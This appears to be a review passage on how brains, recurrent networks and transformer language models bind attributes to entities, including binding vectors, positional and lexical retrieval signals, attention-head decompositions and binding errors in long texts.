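Orthogonal codes aren't always a learned solution to binding. Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023), in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, trained 30 artificial networks on a version of the retrospective task. Each position had its own input units, so the inputs were orthogonal, and the networks represented the two positions in orthogonal subspaces even before training. The upper and lower squares in the monkey experiment also activate different neurons early in the visual system, so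 some of the separation in the prefrontal cortex could come from its inputs.

Training did change the arrangement, however. Midway through, the networks used parallel planes both before and after the cue. By the end, the planes were again nearly orthogonal before the cue and still roughly parallel after it. The need to select an item later therefore favoured storing items separately, even though the networks had started out that way.

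The parallel format after the cue was not necessary. Piwek and colleagues varied how long the networks had to remember the selected colour before reporting it. When this delay was shorter than three processing steps, the networks learned to read the colour directly from orthogonal planes. They aligned the planes only when the delay was longer, perhaps because a shared format makes the memory more robust. The networks usually did this by rotating one plane to match the other, whereas the monkeys moved both items into a new subspace. Alleman and colleagues add that networks trained on such tasks make far fewer swaps than monkeys or people, so researchers have learned little from these networks so far about why selection fails.

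In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) found that mice performed a task better when the subspaces for two memories overlapped more. The mice were trained to compare two tones separated by a one-second delay and, after another delay, to lick a spout if the tones matched. They had to remember the first tone during the first delay and their coming choice during the second. A decoder trained to read the remembered tone from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex could also read the choice, so the two memories shared a subspace.

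This result is a correlation from recordings in six mice. It doesn't conflict with the case for separating items, because by the second delay the mice no longer needed the first tone and could reuse its subspace for the choice with little risk of confusing the two. The monkeys shown two coloured squares, however, had to remember both colours until the cue indicated which one to report.

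## How language models mark which attribute belongs to which entity

A language model that reads "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand" keeps a separate activation vector for each word, so the two countries don't merge, whereas a monkey remembering two coloured squares has to hold both colours in the same neurons. The model still has to record that "Thailand" goes with "Bob". Experiments on several families of models suggest that they do this by adding matching tags to the words that belong together, rather than by giving each person a separate subspace.

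### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which contains thousands of numbers in large models. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds to each vector, and the running total at a token is called its residual stream.

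Attention moves information between tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value (the information to pass on) from each token's vector. It scores each earlier token by the dot product of that token's key with the current token's query, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted values to the current token's vector. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

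### Why a factorised code works across separate tokens

Suppose the model adds tag 1 to "Alice" and tag 2 to "Bob", and gives each country the tag of the person who lives there. At each country's token, four units respond to France, Thailand, tag 1 and tag 2 respectively.

| What the text says | "France" token | "Thailand" token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in France, Bob in Thailand | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
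| Alice in Thailand, Bob in France | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The code at each token is factorised, since the component for France is the same whoever lives there. The model keeps the two countries' vectors separate. If it stored only their sum, it would lose the pairing, as in the original four-unit example. When a question about Bob produces a query containing tag 2, attention can give most of its weight to the country with that tag.

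A transformer's design keeps tokens separate by giving each one its own vector. If these vectors were joined into one long vector, each token would have its own set of units, and these sets would span orthogonal subspaces. Smolensky's tensor products work the same way when each role has its own units. The model doesn't have to learn this separation, but its memory grows with every token it reads. It still has to learn which tokens go together.

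### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such tags in Meta's LLaMA models and in Pythia, another family of language models. In their main task, the model read that two people lived in the capital cities of two countries, and then had to name the city where one of them lived. They proposed that the activation for the *k*-th entity or attribute is a sum:

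- entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)
- attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand". The b terms are binding vectors, which depend on the pair, not on its content. The binding vectors for an entity and its attribute needn't be identical, as long as the model can match them.

In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for one country with those from the same place in another text. When asked about the first person, the model then gave the new country's capital, while its answer about the second person stayed the same. They also altered the position information that attention uses, so that the two people's activations appeared to have swapped places in the text. This had almost no effect on the answers. Doing the same to the countries had a small effect, mainly because the model favours attributes that come later.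 The model therefore doesn't match people to countries simply by which words are closest together.

A more direct test changed the tags and left the content alone. From 500 samples, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the activations of second and first attributes:

Δ_A = b_A(second) − b_A(first)

Averaging over many countries cancels the content and leaves the difference between the tags. Adding Δ_A to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags. The same procedure was applied to the people. The table shows how often the model's answer followed the original text, after a correction for the model's bias towards later attributes.

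| Change | First person (%) | Second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange both | 97 | 99 |
| Random shift of the countries | 98 | 100 |
| Random shift of the people | 98 | 100 |

Exchanging the tags reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the model was consistently choosing the other person's city. If the exchange had merely disrupted the model, accuracy would have fallen to about 50 per cent. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original pairing, as the additive form predicts. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

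Feng and Steinhardt then used a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to test which vectors can serve as tags. They first removed the difference between the two pairs' tags, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave each pair a new tag from a plane of possible binding vectors. Accuracy was high again when the new tags were far apart on the plane, even if they were combinations the model hadn't produced, but stayed near 50 per cent when the tags were close together.

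Attention could produce this confusion when two tags are similar. Suppose a query's score with the matching tag is 4, and attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, as in a standard transformer. If the other tag is orthogonal, its score is 0, and the matching token gets 98 per cent of the weight. If the two tags are the same length and have a cosine of 0.9, the other tag's score is 3.6, and the matching token gets only 60 per cent.

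Binding vectors also transferred between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's own binding vectors with estimated ones. Accuracy was 88 per cent with vectors estimated from the same task, 80 per cent with vectors from a task about people's favourite foods, and 71 per cent with vectors from one about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected by chance.

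But the models don't always use tags. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model, a multiple-choice task with options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review. They then replaced some of its activations with those from a text in which the letters were swapped, but only at the end of each option's word and the space after it. This nearly always changed the answer to match the swapped letters. Since those tokens were the same in both texts, their activations must have contained the letter as well as the option. In this task, the model had combined the letter and the option at one position instead of marking them with a shared tag.

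### Order of mention

If tags don't depend on content, they could number the pairs. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such numbering in texts that listed seven objects and the box holding each. In one text, Box Z held the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Box Z contains the".

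They collected activations for the box's letter in this last sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lay along one direction in the order they appeared in the text. Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the answer. One step gave "stone" instead of "coffee", two steps gave "map", and three steps gave "map" again instead of the fourth item, "coat". Dai and colleagues suggest that such repeats occur because each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step can land in the same range or skip one.

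Dai and colleagues separated order of mention from a token's position in the text by putting filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which moved the boxes to later positions without changing their order. Values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with position.

The direction also encoded order in a version where the text paired nothing and said only that the objects and boxes were scattered around. Objects and boxes in matching positions, such as the first object and the first box, still had similar values, with only a slightly weaker correlation. The direction therefore records order in general, and the model can use it for binding when paired items have matching positions. These experiments analysed only the question at the end, so they don't show how the model tags items when it first reads them.

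*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models pass order information through equivalent subspaces whether the text states where an object is or describes someone putting it there. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found lexical and reflexive signals as well as positional ones in the tokens for entities, so order isn't the only signal available for retrieval.

Xie and colleagues found a separate plane for each rank in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, whereas in Llama2-7B rank is roughly a coordinate along one line. Seven ranks can therefore share one direction, as long as their points on the line are distinguishable.

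### A grid of entities and relations

One number is not enough to tag attributes when an entity has several. Suppose a text reports where Sean and Jose were born and where each lives now. If a tag identifies only the person, Jose's two cities have the same tag, which doesn't distinguish his birthplace from his current home. Feng and Steinhardt tested pairs of sentences that each link a name, a country and a hobby, but they kept one of the three the same within each pair.

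*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes that models use pairs of indices, called cells, with one index for the entity and one for the relation.

| | Born in (relation 1) | Lives in (relation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sean (entity 1) | Phoenix: cell 1, 1 | Perm: cell 1, 2 |
| Jose (entity 2) | Austin: cell 2, 1 | Berlin: cell 2, 2 |

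One study tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on short stories in five domains, including cities, jobs and family relations. Each story had three entities, each with one attribute for each of four relations, making 12 attributes in total. Another language model wrote 1,000 stories for each domain from tables of facts.

To find the indices, Dai and colleagues took the layer 15 activation at each attribute's token and labelled it with its cell. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which activity varies most closely with a set of labels. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. The method failed when they assigned the labels at random. Prediction was best in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20.

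The attributes formed a grid when plotted along the first two directions, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. The grid adds little evidence, because any two numbers that a linear method can predict will form one when plotted against each other. The activations seem to preserve mainly the order of the indices, since partial least squares worked nearly as well with labels of 1, 3, 9 and 27 as with 1, 2, 3 and 4.

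Causal interventions provide stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues gave the model the prompt "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", and it had to infer from the example that the question was about where people live. They then moved an attribute's activation towards 10,000 points across the plane and recorded the attribute's logit at each. The logit was highest in the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly with distance. In some domains, though, cells overlapped so much that the plane couldn't separate them, so two dimensions don't always capture the whole code.

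In a steering experiment, they changed the index in the question. Let W be the matrix that projects an activation h into the subspace, and let s be the average displacement between one index and the next. The new activation is

h* = h + αWᵀs

where α sets the strength of the change. Shifting the relation index of "Perm" in the example should make the model look for a different fact about Jose. Shifting the entity index of "Jose" should make it look for the same fact about someone else. In both models, these changes lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the new cell. Changing either index at the last token had the same effect. This suggests that the model takes the relation from the example and the person from the question, combines the two at the last token, and then looks for an attribute in that cell.

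As a control, Dai and colleagues disturbed the attributes' activations either within the cell subspace, which sharply reduced accuracy, or along random directions, which hardly changed it. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance would lower accuracy, but the control is easy to pass. Activations in these models have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction is nearly orthogonal to most of the directions the models rely on. The steering results are more informative because they test a prediction about which answer should replace the original.

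The relation index reflects more than a count of words or attributes. When Dai and colleagues changed the order of the second and third entities' facts, each attribute stayed roughly in the column where the first entity had introduced its relation. A projection learned from the reordered stories still explained about 80 per cent of the variation in the original indices. The index also carries some meaning, so it isn't a completely abstract tag. Jobs that a person did had similar representations in the subspace, as did jobs that a person hated or disliked.

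Dai and colleagues also report that the subspaces for different domains share a structure. A projection learned from stories about cities may work poorly for stories about jobs, but it works much better after adding a translation vector, the average difference between the two domains. However, they calculated a separate vector for each cell, so the vector itself can supply the index the projection is supposed to recover. They acknowledge that the vectors contain some index information. In some cases, the vector alone predicted the indices better than the activations it was meant to correct.

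The stories were also regular, with machine-written prose and three entities each. On real documents, prediction was better for texts that resembled the training examples. The study doesn't explain how the model assigns indices, or what happens when the same word is an entity in one sentence and an attribute in the next.

### When networks learn to use tags

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to see what makes such tags appear. Each input listed two entities with their attributes, then repeated one entity, and the network had to output that entity's attribute. They then swapped the binding vectors and measured how often the network switched to the other attribute, which they call the flip rate.

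The flip rate was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100 per cent with much larger vocabularies. It fell from 100 to 44 per cent when each token had only one role in training, either entity or attribute. Li and Webb had expected varied data to favour tags because it makes token-specific shortcuts less useful. But every input paired entities and attributes afresh, so knowing that a token is always an attribute doesn't reveal which entity it belongs to. It is therefore less clear why fixed roles weakened the tags.

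A simpler network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent, so attention isn't necessary for learning tags. However, this network still received each token through its own input units. Li and Webb don't know how it matches the tags.

### What is orthogonal to what?

These results don't show that language models give each entity an orthogonal subspace. In the additive form, replacing France with Thailand changes the activation by f_A(Thailand) − f_A(France), whichever tag is present. The content directions for the two people are then parallel, with a subspace correlation of 1, whereas orthogonal subspaces would have a correlation of 0. Feng and Steinhardt didn't measure this correlation, but swapping tags worked in their experiments because the same shift could be used for many different countries.

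The tags could still be orthogonal to one another, but the experiments with binding vectors can't show this because they recover only the differences between tags. Suppose two tags are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. Adding (2, 2) to both tags and subtracting it from every content vector leaves every activation unchanged, but the tags become (3, 2) and (2, 3), which have a cosine of 0.92. The distance between the tags stays the same, so it is a better measure than cosine of whether the model can distinguish them.

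The order direction and the cell grid don't establish whether the model uses orthogonal subspaces either. Principal components are perpendicular by construction, regardless of how the model encodes information. Dai and colleagues plotted entity and relation indices on a plane but didn't report the angle between the entity and relation directions in the full activity space.

A tag subspace could also be orthogonal to the content subspace, so that changing a tag wouldn't make "France" look like another country. None of these studies measured the angle between the two subspaces. To explain why a projection fails in a new domain, Dai and colleagues assume that the index directions can overlap with the directions for context.

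Tags and content can have separate functions without being orthogonal. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. They found a subspace of at most four dimensions that controls which colour the model reports. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a person's belief, also worked for others, such as the past. The subspace acts at the token for the entity or the question, while the colour has a separate, reusable code at its own token. This supports the distinction between a tag and its content, but does not show whether the two are orthogonal.

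Sharing the content code also uses fewer dimensions. With 12 cells and 100 dimensions of content, separate orthogonal subspaces would need 1,200 dimensions, while a shared code needs 100 plus a few for the tags.

### When one token has to hold two items

Tags lose this advantage when two pairs must share a token. If a single vector holds attributes from cells (1, 2) and (2, 1), their indices sum to (3, 3), the same total as for cells (1, 1) and (2, 2). Separate subspaces could help distinguish these cases.

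*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B represents the traits of the current and previous characters at the same token. The model read descriptions of eight characters, each suggesting one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. At the end of each sentence, Bogdan and Lindsey tried to decode the traits of all the characters so far, using a set of linear classifiers and a routing system that learned which classifier to use for each character. One classifier came to specialise in the character being described and another in the previous character.

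The weights of these two classifiers correlated at only 0.11, which Bogdan and Lindsey interpret as largely orthogonal codes, or "slots". This is a measurement of separate subspaces for two entities, but a classifier's weights can differ from the directions in which the model writes information, just as dual vectors differ from the roles they read. Training noise can also lower the correlation even when the underlying codes are alike, as noise did for the value directions estimated in monkeys.

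The slots depend on whether a character is current or previous, not on who the character is. Johnston and colleagues found a similar arrangement for current and remembered offers in several areas of the monkey brain. Qwen3-32B, however, uses the previous character's slot for only some questions. When Bogdan and Lindsey changed that slot by replacing or adding to activations, this affected the model's answers about who came after Alice and whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits, but not its answer when asked to name the tall character. The model answered that question using the tokens where the text had first described the character. A decoder could recover which trait belonged to which character from the later tokens, but the model didn't use that information to answer the question.

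Another test used sentences in which two pairings share an object, so that a single token might have to hold both: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." If a model simply added up the names and verbs at each object, "food" and "drinks" would both receive Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes, and the model couldn't tell who prepared what. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. With shared objects, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance and several larger models often made mistakes, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. Those two models may form conjunctive codes, use separate slots, or move one of the pairings to a neighbouring token, but the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

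A small transformer in Li and Webb's study learned to use two items at one token. It saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and had to complete the new group in the same pattern. At the last position, the early layers held the two new tokens in separate subspaces for A and B. The middle layers rotated these subspaces according to the pattern, so that later layers could always read the answer from the same subspace. Li and Webb inferred this from the paths of the activations through the layers and from decoders trained on one pattern and tested on the other. They didn't report the angle between the A and B subspaces. The process resembles the one Panichello and Buschman found in monkeys, where a selected colour moved into a common subspace used for reporting it.

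## How language models retrieve a bound item and confuse it with others

Suppose a language model reads "The hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z, the pen is in box K, the map is in box T" and then the question "Which box is the jam in?" Binding vectors and similar tags can record that the jam and box Z belong together, but the model still has to use the word "jam" in the question to find the letter Z. At the last token of the question, the model first builds up information about which item to retrieve, and then attention retrieves it.

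### Three signals for one answer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger found that the last token carries three signals:

- **Positional:** the jam is in the second pair, so the answer is the box in the second pair.
- **Lexical:** the answer is the box that goes with the word "jam".
- **Reflexive:** the answer is the token Z itself, and the signal is a pointer to it.

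The model needs the reflexive signal when the answer comes before the item named in the question. Tokens in these models receive information only from earlier tokens. Since "Z" comes after "jam", the model can copy "jam" into the vector for "Z", and a search for "jam" will then find that box. But if the question is "What is in box Z?", a search for "Z" can't find the jam this way, because the vector for "jam" can't contain the later "Z". The model has to identify the answer token in an earlier step and pass on a pointer to it.

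In ordinary text, all three signals give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's activation from one text into the model's run on another, having arranged the lists so that each signal led to a different answer. A small version with boxes looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that supplies the activation | hat, Z | pen, K | jam, O | map, T | Which box is the jam in? |
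| Text that receives it | hat, O | jam, Z | pen, K | map, T | Which box is the map in? |

Without the copied activation, the model answers T. The answer changes to K if the activation carries "third pair", to Z if it carries "jam", and to O if it carries a pointer to O.

An answer of O could also mean that the activation already contained the answer and not just a pointer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a supplying text whose answer didn't appear in the receiving text. When they copied the activation at the layer just before the retrieval step, the model didn't give that answer, as expected if the activation held only a pointer, which would have nothing to point to. When they copied it one layer later, the model did give the answer.

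### Why the middle of a list is harder

The main experiments used lists of 20 groups. In a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the positional signal almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many other answers matched none of the three signals but came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated.

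The lexical and reflexive signals had more influence in the middle of the list. The lexical signal dominated when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive signal dominated when the answer came first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Some earlier studies had found only a positional signal, but they used lists of two or three groups, which have at most one middle group.

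A short formula predicts the score of the item in group i:

Yᵢ = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L · [i = i_L] + w_R · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w set the strength of each signal.

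For the small Gemma model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Replacing the bell curve with a spike at a single group reduced this to 0.85. A positional spike alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely.

The formula suggests why models confuse neighbouring items. Suppose the positional signal gives the right item a score of 2 and each of its two neighbours a score of 1.8, and the model picks each item with probability proportional to e raised to its score. It then picks the right item 38 per cent of the time. If the lexical signal adds 3 to the right item's score, this rises to 92 per cent. Monkeys recalling a sequence also tended to misplace items by one rank.

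When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the small Gemma model relied less on the lexical signal, and the positional signal became more spread out. With 10,000 tokens of filler, little positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

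### Order and identity inside an attention head

The positional and lexical signals should be detectable in the queries and keys that attention compares. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, isolated them in individual attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. For the positional signal, the method has four steps:

1. Take the query q from the end of the question and the key k from each box's letter.
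2. Average the grid of products qkᵀ over boxes whose place in the list matches that of the item in the question. This gives C⁺.
3. Do the same for boxes in other places, which gives C⁻.
4. Subtract C⁻ from C⁺, and find the few directions that account for 99 per cent of what remains.

Anything that doesn't depend on order contributes equally to both averages and cancels. For the lexical signal, Lee and colleagues compared texts that differed only in whether the box held, say, jam or a pen.

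With nine items in the list, order usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. When Lee and colleagues swapped two boxes' order components in the keys, some of the head's attention moved from the correct box to the other one. Swapping the identity components had a similar effect, and swapping both moved most of the attention. Swapping components in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

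The same method splits a head's score for each box into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In one example, order gave some weight to one wrong box and identity gave some weight to another. The remainder shows that the head also responds to something other than order and identity.

Each of these subspaces holds one kind of information for all the items. All nine boxes share the order subspace, where each place in the list is a different point. That subspace has only three dimensions, too few to keep nine places mutually orthogonal, which may be one reason why neighbouring places are easy to confuse.

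The order and identity subspaces may also overlap. Lee and colleagues remove the order part before measuring the identity part, so any overlap counts only once. A head in Llama 3.1 8B has 128 dimensions, ample room to keep the two apart. In simple attention heads that Lee and colleagues trained, two variables shared dimensions only when the head had too few to separate them.

### Retrieving a token by its role

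Sometimes the prompt doesn't name the item to retrieve, and the model has to infer that item's role. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "cat dog cat, sun tree sun, pen cup". The pattern is ABA, so the next word is "pen". If the examples had followed ABB, it would have been "cup". The words were random, so word associations couldn't help, but the model was right 95 per cent of the time.

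Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that do this in sequence:

1. **Symbol-abstraction heads** compare the third word of each example with the first two. In "sun tree sun", the third word matches the first, so these heads mark it as an A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads** use the marks from earlier examples to predict that the next word will also be an A.
3. **Retrieval heads** find the word in the A position of the unfinished example, "pen", and copy it to the output.

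The third step turns a role into its filler, as unbinding does in a tensor product.

To test whether the first two groups represent roles rather than particular words, Yang and colleagues used pairs such as "sun tree sun" and "tree sun sun". Both end in "sun", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the heads' outputs from one text to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern. As the researchers disabled the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable nearly all of the less important heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

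The outputs of the first two groups were most alike when the roles matched, but they also retained some information about the words, so the roles weren't completely abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on what a problem is about as well as on its form.

### Rotating the needed token into the output

The small transformers that Li and Webb trained on a similar task developed symbol-abstraction heads but not the other two groups of heads. Instead, they relied on the rotation mentioned earlier, which moves the needed token, A or B, into the subspace that the output reads.

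As a two-coordinate example, suppose the horizontal coordinate holds A, the vertical coordinate holds B, and the output is always the vertical coordinate. If A is 3 and B is 1, the point is (3, 1). Under the ABB rule, the network leaves the point where it is, so the output is 1. Under ABA, the network rotates the point a quarter turn to (−1, 3), so the output is 3.

When Li and Webb tested their decoders on the opposite rule, the decoders still identified which token was A and which was B in the first five of the 12 layers. In the last five, they instead tracked which token was the right answer.

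To test whether a network represents the rule abstractly, Li and Webb calculated the average activation for each rule at the third token of the example. They then subtracted one rule's average from the activation, added the other's, and counted how often the network gave the other rule's answer. This flip rate depended on how varied the training data were.

| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
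|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens always in the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The result for 200 examples shows little about binding, because those networks memorised their training data and failed on new questions. The last row is more informative. Networks trained with fixed roles did well on new questions of the same kind but hardly responded to the change of rule, so they must have used another method. With 100 tokens, they also failed when a test reversed the roles.

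But with low variety, networks may only take longer to learn the abstract method. Li and Webb usually measured the flip rate when a network first became accurate. When they trained networks with small vocabularies for much longer, the flip rate eventually rose sharply.

As in the binding task, a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent, this time in all five runs. But the flip rate tests only whether a network uses an abstract code for the rule in the example, not whether the new tokens occupy separate subspaces or whether the network rotates them.

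The slots for current and previous characters in Qwen3-32B also aren't simple rotations of each other. If they were, any two traits would be equally similar in both slots. Bogdan and Lindsey found that the similarities in the two slots correlated at only 0.34, although noise in the classifiers could have lowered this figure. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, by contrast, the planes for different ranks all contained the same ring of locations.

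### Different subspaces for reporting and inferring

A model may use one stored value in several ways. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, while red and brown ones go to Ben. The model could report an object's colour or infer who should receive it. For each kind of answer, they searched for a subspace where copying in the contents from another text would change that answer. The table shows how often each subspace changed each answer in Qwen and in Falcon3-3B, a model from another family.

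| Subspace trained to change | Model | Reported colour changes (%) | Inferred person changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 0 |
| Person | Qwen2.5-3B | 32 | 100 |
| Colour | Falcon3-3B | 100 | 49 |
| Person | Falcon3-3B | 29 | 100 |

The two subspaces were nearly orthogonal in both models, with an average cosine of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3. But intervening on the colour subspace changed almost half of Falcon3's inferences, so a small cosine doesn't guarantee that changing one answer won't affect the other. The near-orthogonality could also be due to chance, because the space has thousands of dimensions.

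These subspaces separate two uses of one object's colour rather than two objects. Another experiment is closer to binding because it gives the same object different values in different contexts. In one text, Alice used to believe that a cup was one colour and now believes it is another. The same subspace at the colour's own token worked for both beliefs, so the model reused its code for the colour. But the subspaces that selected the past or present belief were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of at most 0.26, and intervening on one changed only the answer about that belief. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that their training method isolates whatever distinguishes the two contexts, which would favour separate directions.

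The models also represented objects and contexts fairly separately. Adding one contribution for the object and another for the context explained 92 to 95 per cent of the variation in average activations across three model families. The cosine between the object directions and the context directions was about 0.3, or an angle of roughly 73 degrees.

### Binding errors in long texts

Capable models make few binding errors on short lists. Steele and colleagues found no swap errors when GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini and Llama-70B had to track eight objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) report in *Legible Failures* that Qwen2.5-14B chose the right partner 97.9 per cent of the time on a list of eight random pairs.

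Repeated changes to the same item are much harder. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models streams in which 46 categories, such as "musical instrument", kept receiving new values. With three values per category, the models recalled the latest one 94 per cent of the time on average. With 300, they recalled the latest value only 3 per cent of the time, but still recalled the first 25 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 170 out of 188 on a measure of recall for latest values across all stream lengths.

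When the models failed to give the latest value, they gave an earlier value from the same category 56 per cent of the time. In most of the other errors, they gave no value at all. Only 0.7 per cent of errors were values from another category, and 0.2 per cent were invented values. The models kept the link between category and value but failed to identify which value was current.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, which gave an old value of the right variable in 331 of 333 failures. Texts of the same length without updates caused almost no errors. Newer models handle this simple version well. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-5 answered all 36 questions correctly, while GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of them.

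In September 2026, models still made errors on more complicated records. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs in which 2,048 operations moved items among 16 slots, then asked what a slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though a length limit cut off nine of Opus's responses. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state. These logs test more than binding, because the model also has to carry out a long chain of moves, and one mistake can make every later step wrong.

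Competition in attention can explain the errors with simple updates. Suppose the current value's attention score is 1 point higher than that of each old value. With *k* old values, the current one receives a share of

1/(1 + k/e)

of the attention. This is 73 per cent with one old value, 40 per cent with four and 4 per cent with 64. The current value is still the best match, but the old ones together outweigh it.

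Items with similar names or descriptions cause mistakes even without updates. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that chose the right tool but applied it to the wrong thing, for example by emailing the wrong Alex or rescheduling the wrong launch event. Every model family tested made such errors, and none chose the wrong tool. Some requests were ambiguous, so not every mistake means that the model confused two items it could have told apart.

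### The right pairing can survive a wrong answer

A model can give a wrong answer while still retaining the right pairing, as in many of the monkeys' swaps. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, a linear decoder reading the activation at the answer position still assigned the current value an average probability of 85 per cent. The model also attended more to old values on these trials. To test whether this caused the errors, Guo and colleagues replaced the old values' keys with keys from similar texts that the model had answered correctly. This closed about half the gap between the failed and successful runs, measured by how strongly the model favoured the current value over an old one. Replacing the current value's key made the error worse.

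The result for lists of pairs is weaker. Ravulapalli and colleagues examined errors in 14 open models with up to 7 billion parameters. On average, a decoder recovered the right partner on about 32 per cent of the trials that a model got wrong, while guessing among the eight partners would recover it on 12.5 per cent. So the right pairing was sometimes available, but on most errors the decoder couldn't find it.

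Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the activation towards the partner the decoder predicted, without using the correct answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. Random pushes of the same size corrected fewer errors. However, in some models the method made up to 36 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong.

Repeating a pairing close to the question can also help. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B failed all 400 trials when about 1,000 tokens and a competing variable separated a value from the question. When the text repeated the correct pairing every 128 tokens, the model answered 399 correctly. The repetition puts the answer near the question, so this result doesn't show that the model had kept the original pairing.

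## What binding means for reading a model's features

Researchers often describe a model's activity as a list of active features. For a picture of two objects, the list might be "red, blue, square, circle". That list fits both a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle. The model may still represent which color goes with which shape, but the list leaves that out.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information such a list of features omits. Its feature code records which features are present, and its object code records which combinations of features are present. The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. Suppose every picture contains one square and one circle, each equally likely to be red or blue. Specifying one of the four possible pictures takes 2 bits. The list of features provides 1.5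 bits on average, because it identifies the picture when both shapes are the same colour but leaves two possibilities when they differ. In this example, a reading can therefore recover three-quarters of the information about the objects without recording which colour belongs to which shape.

### Probes and dictionaries

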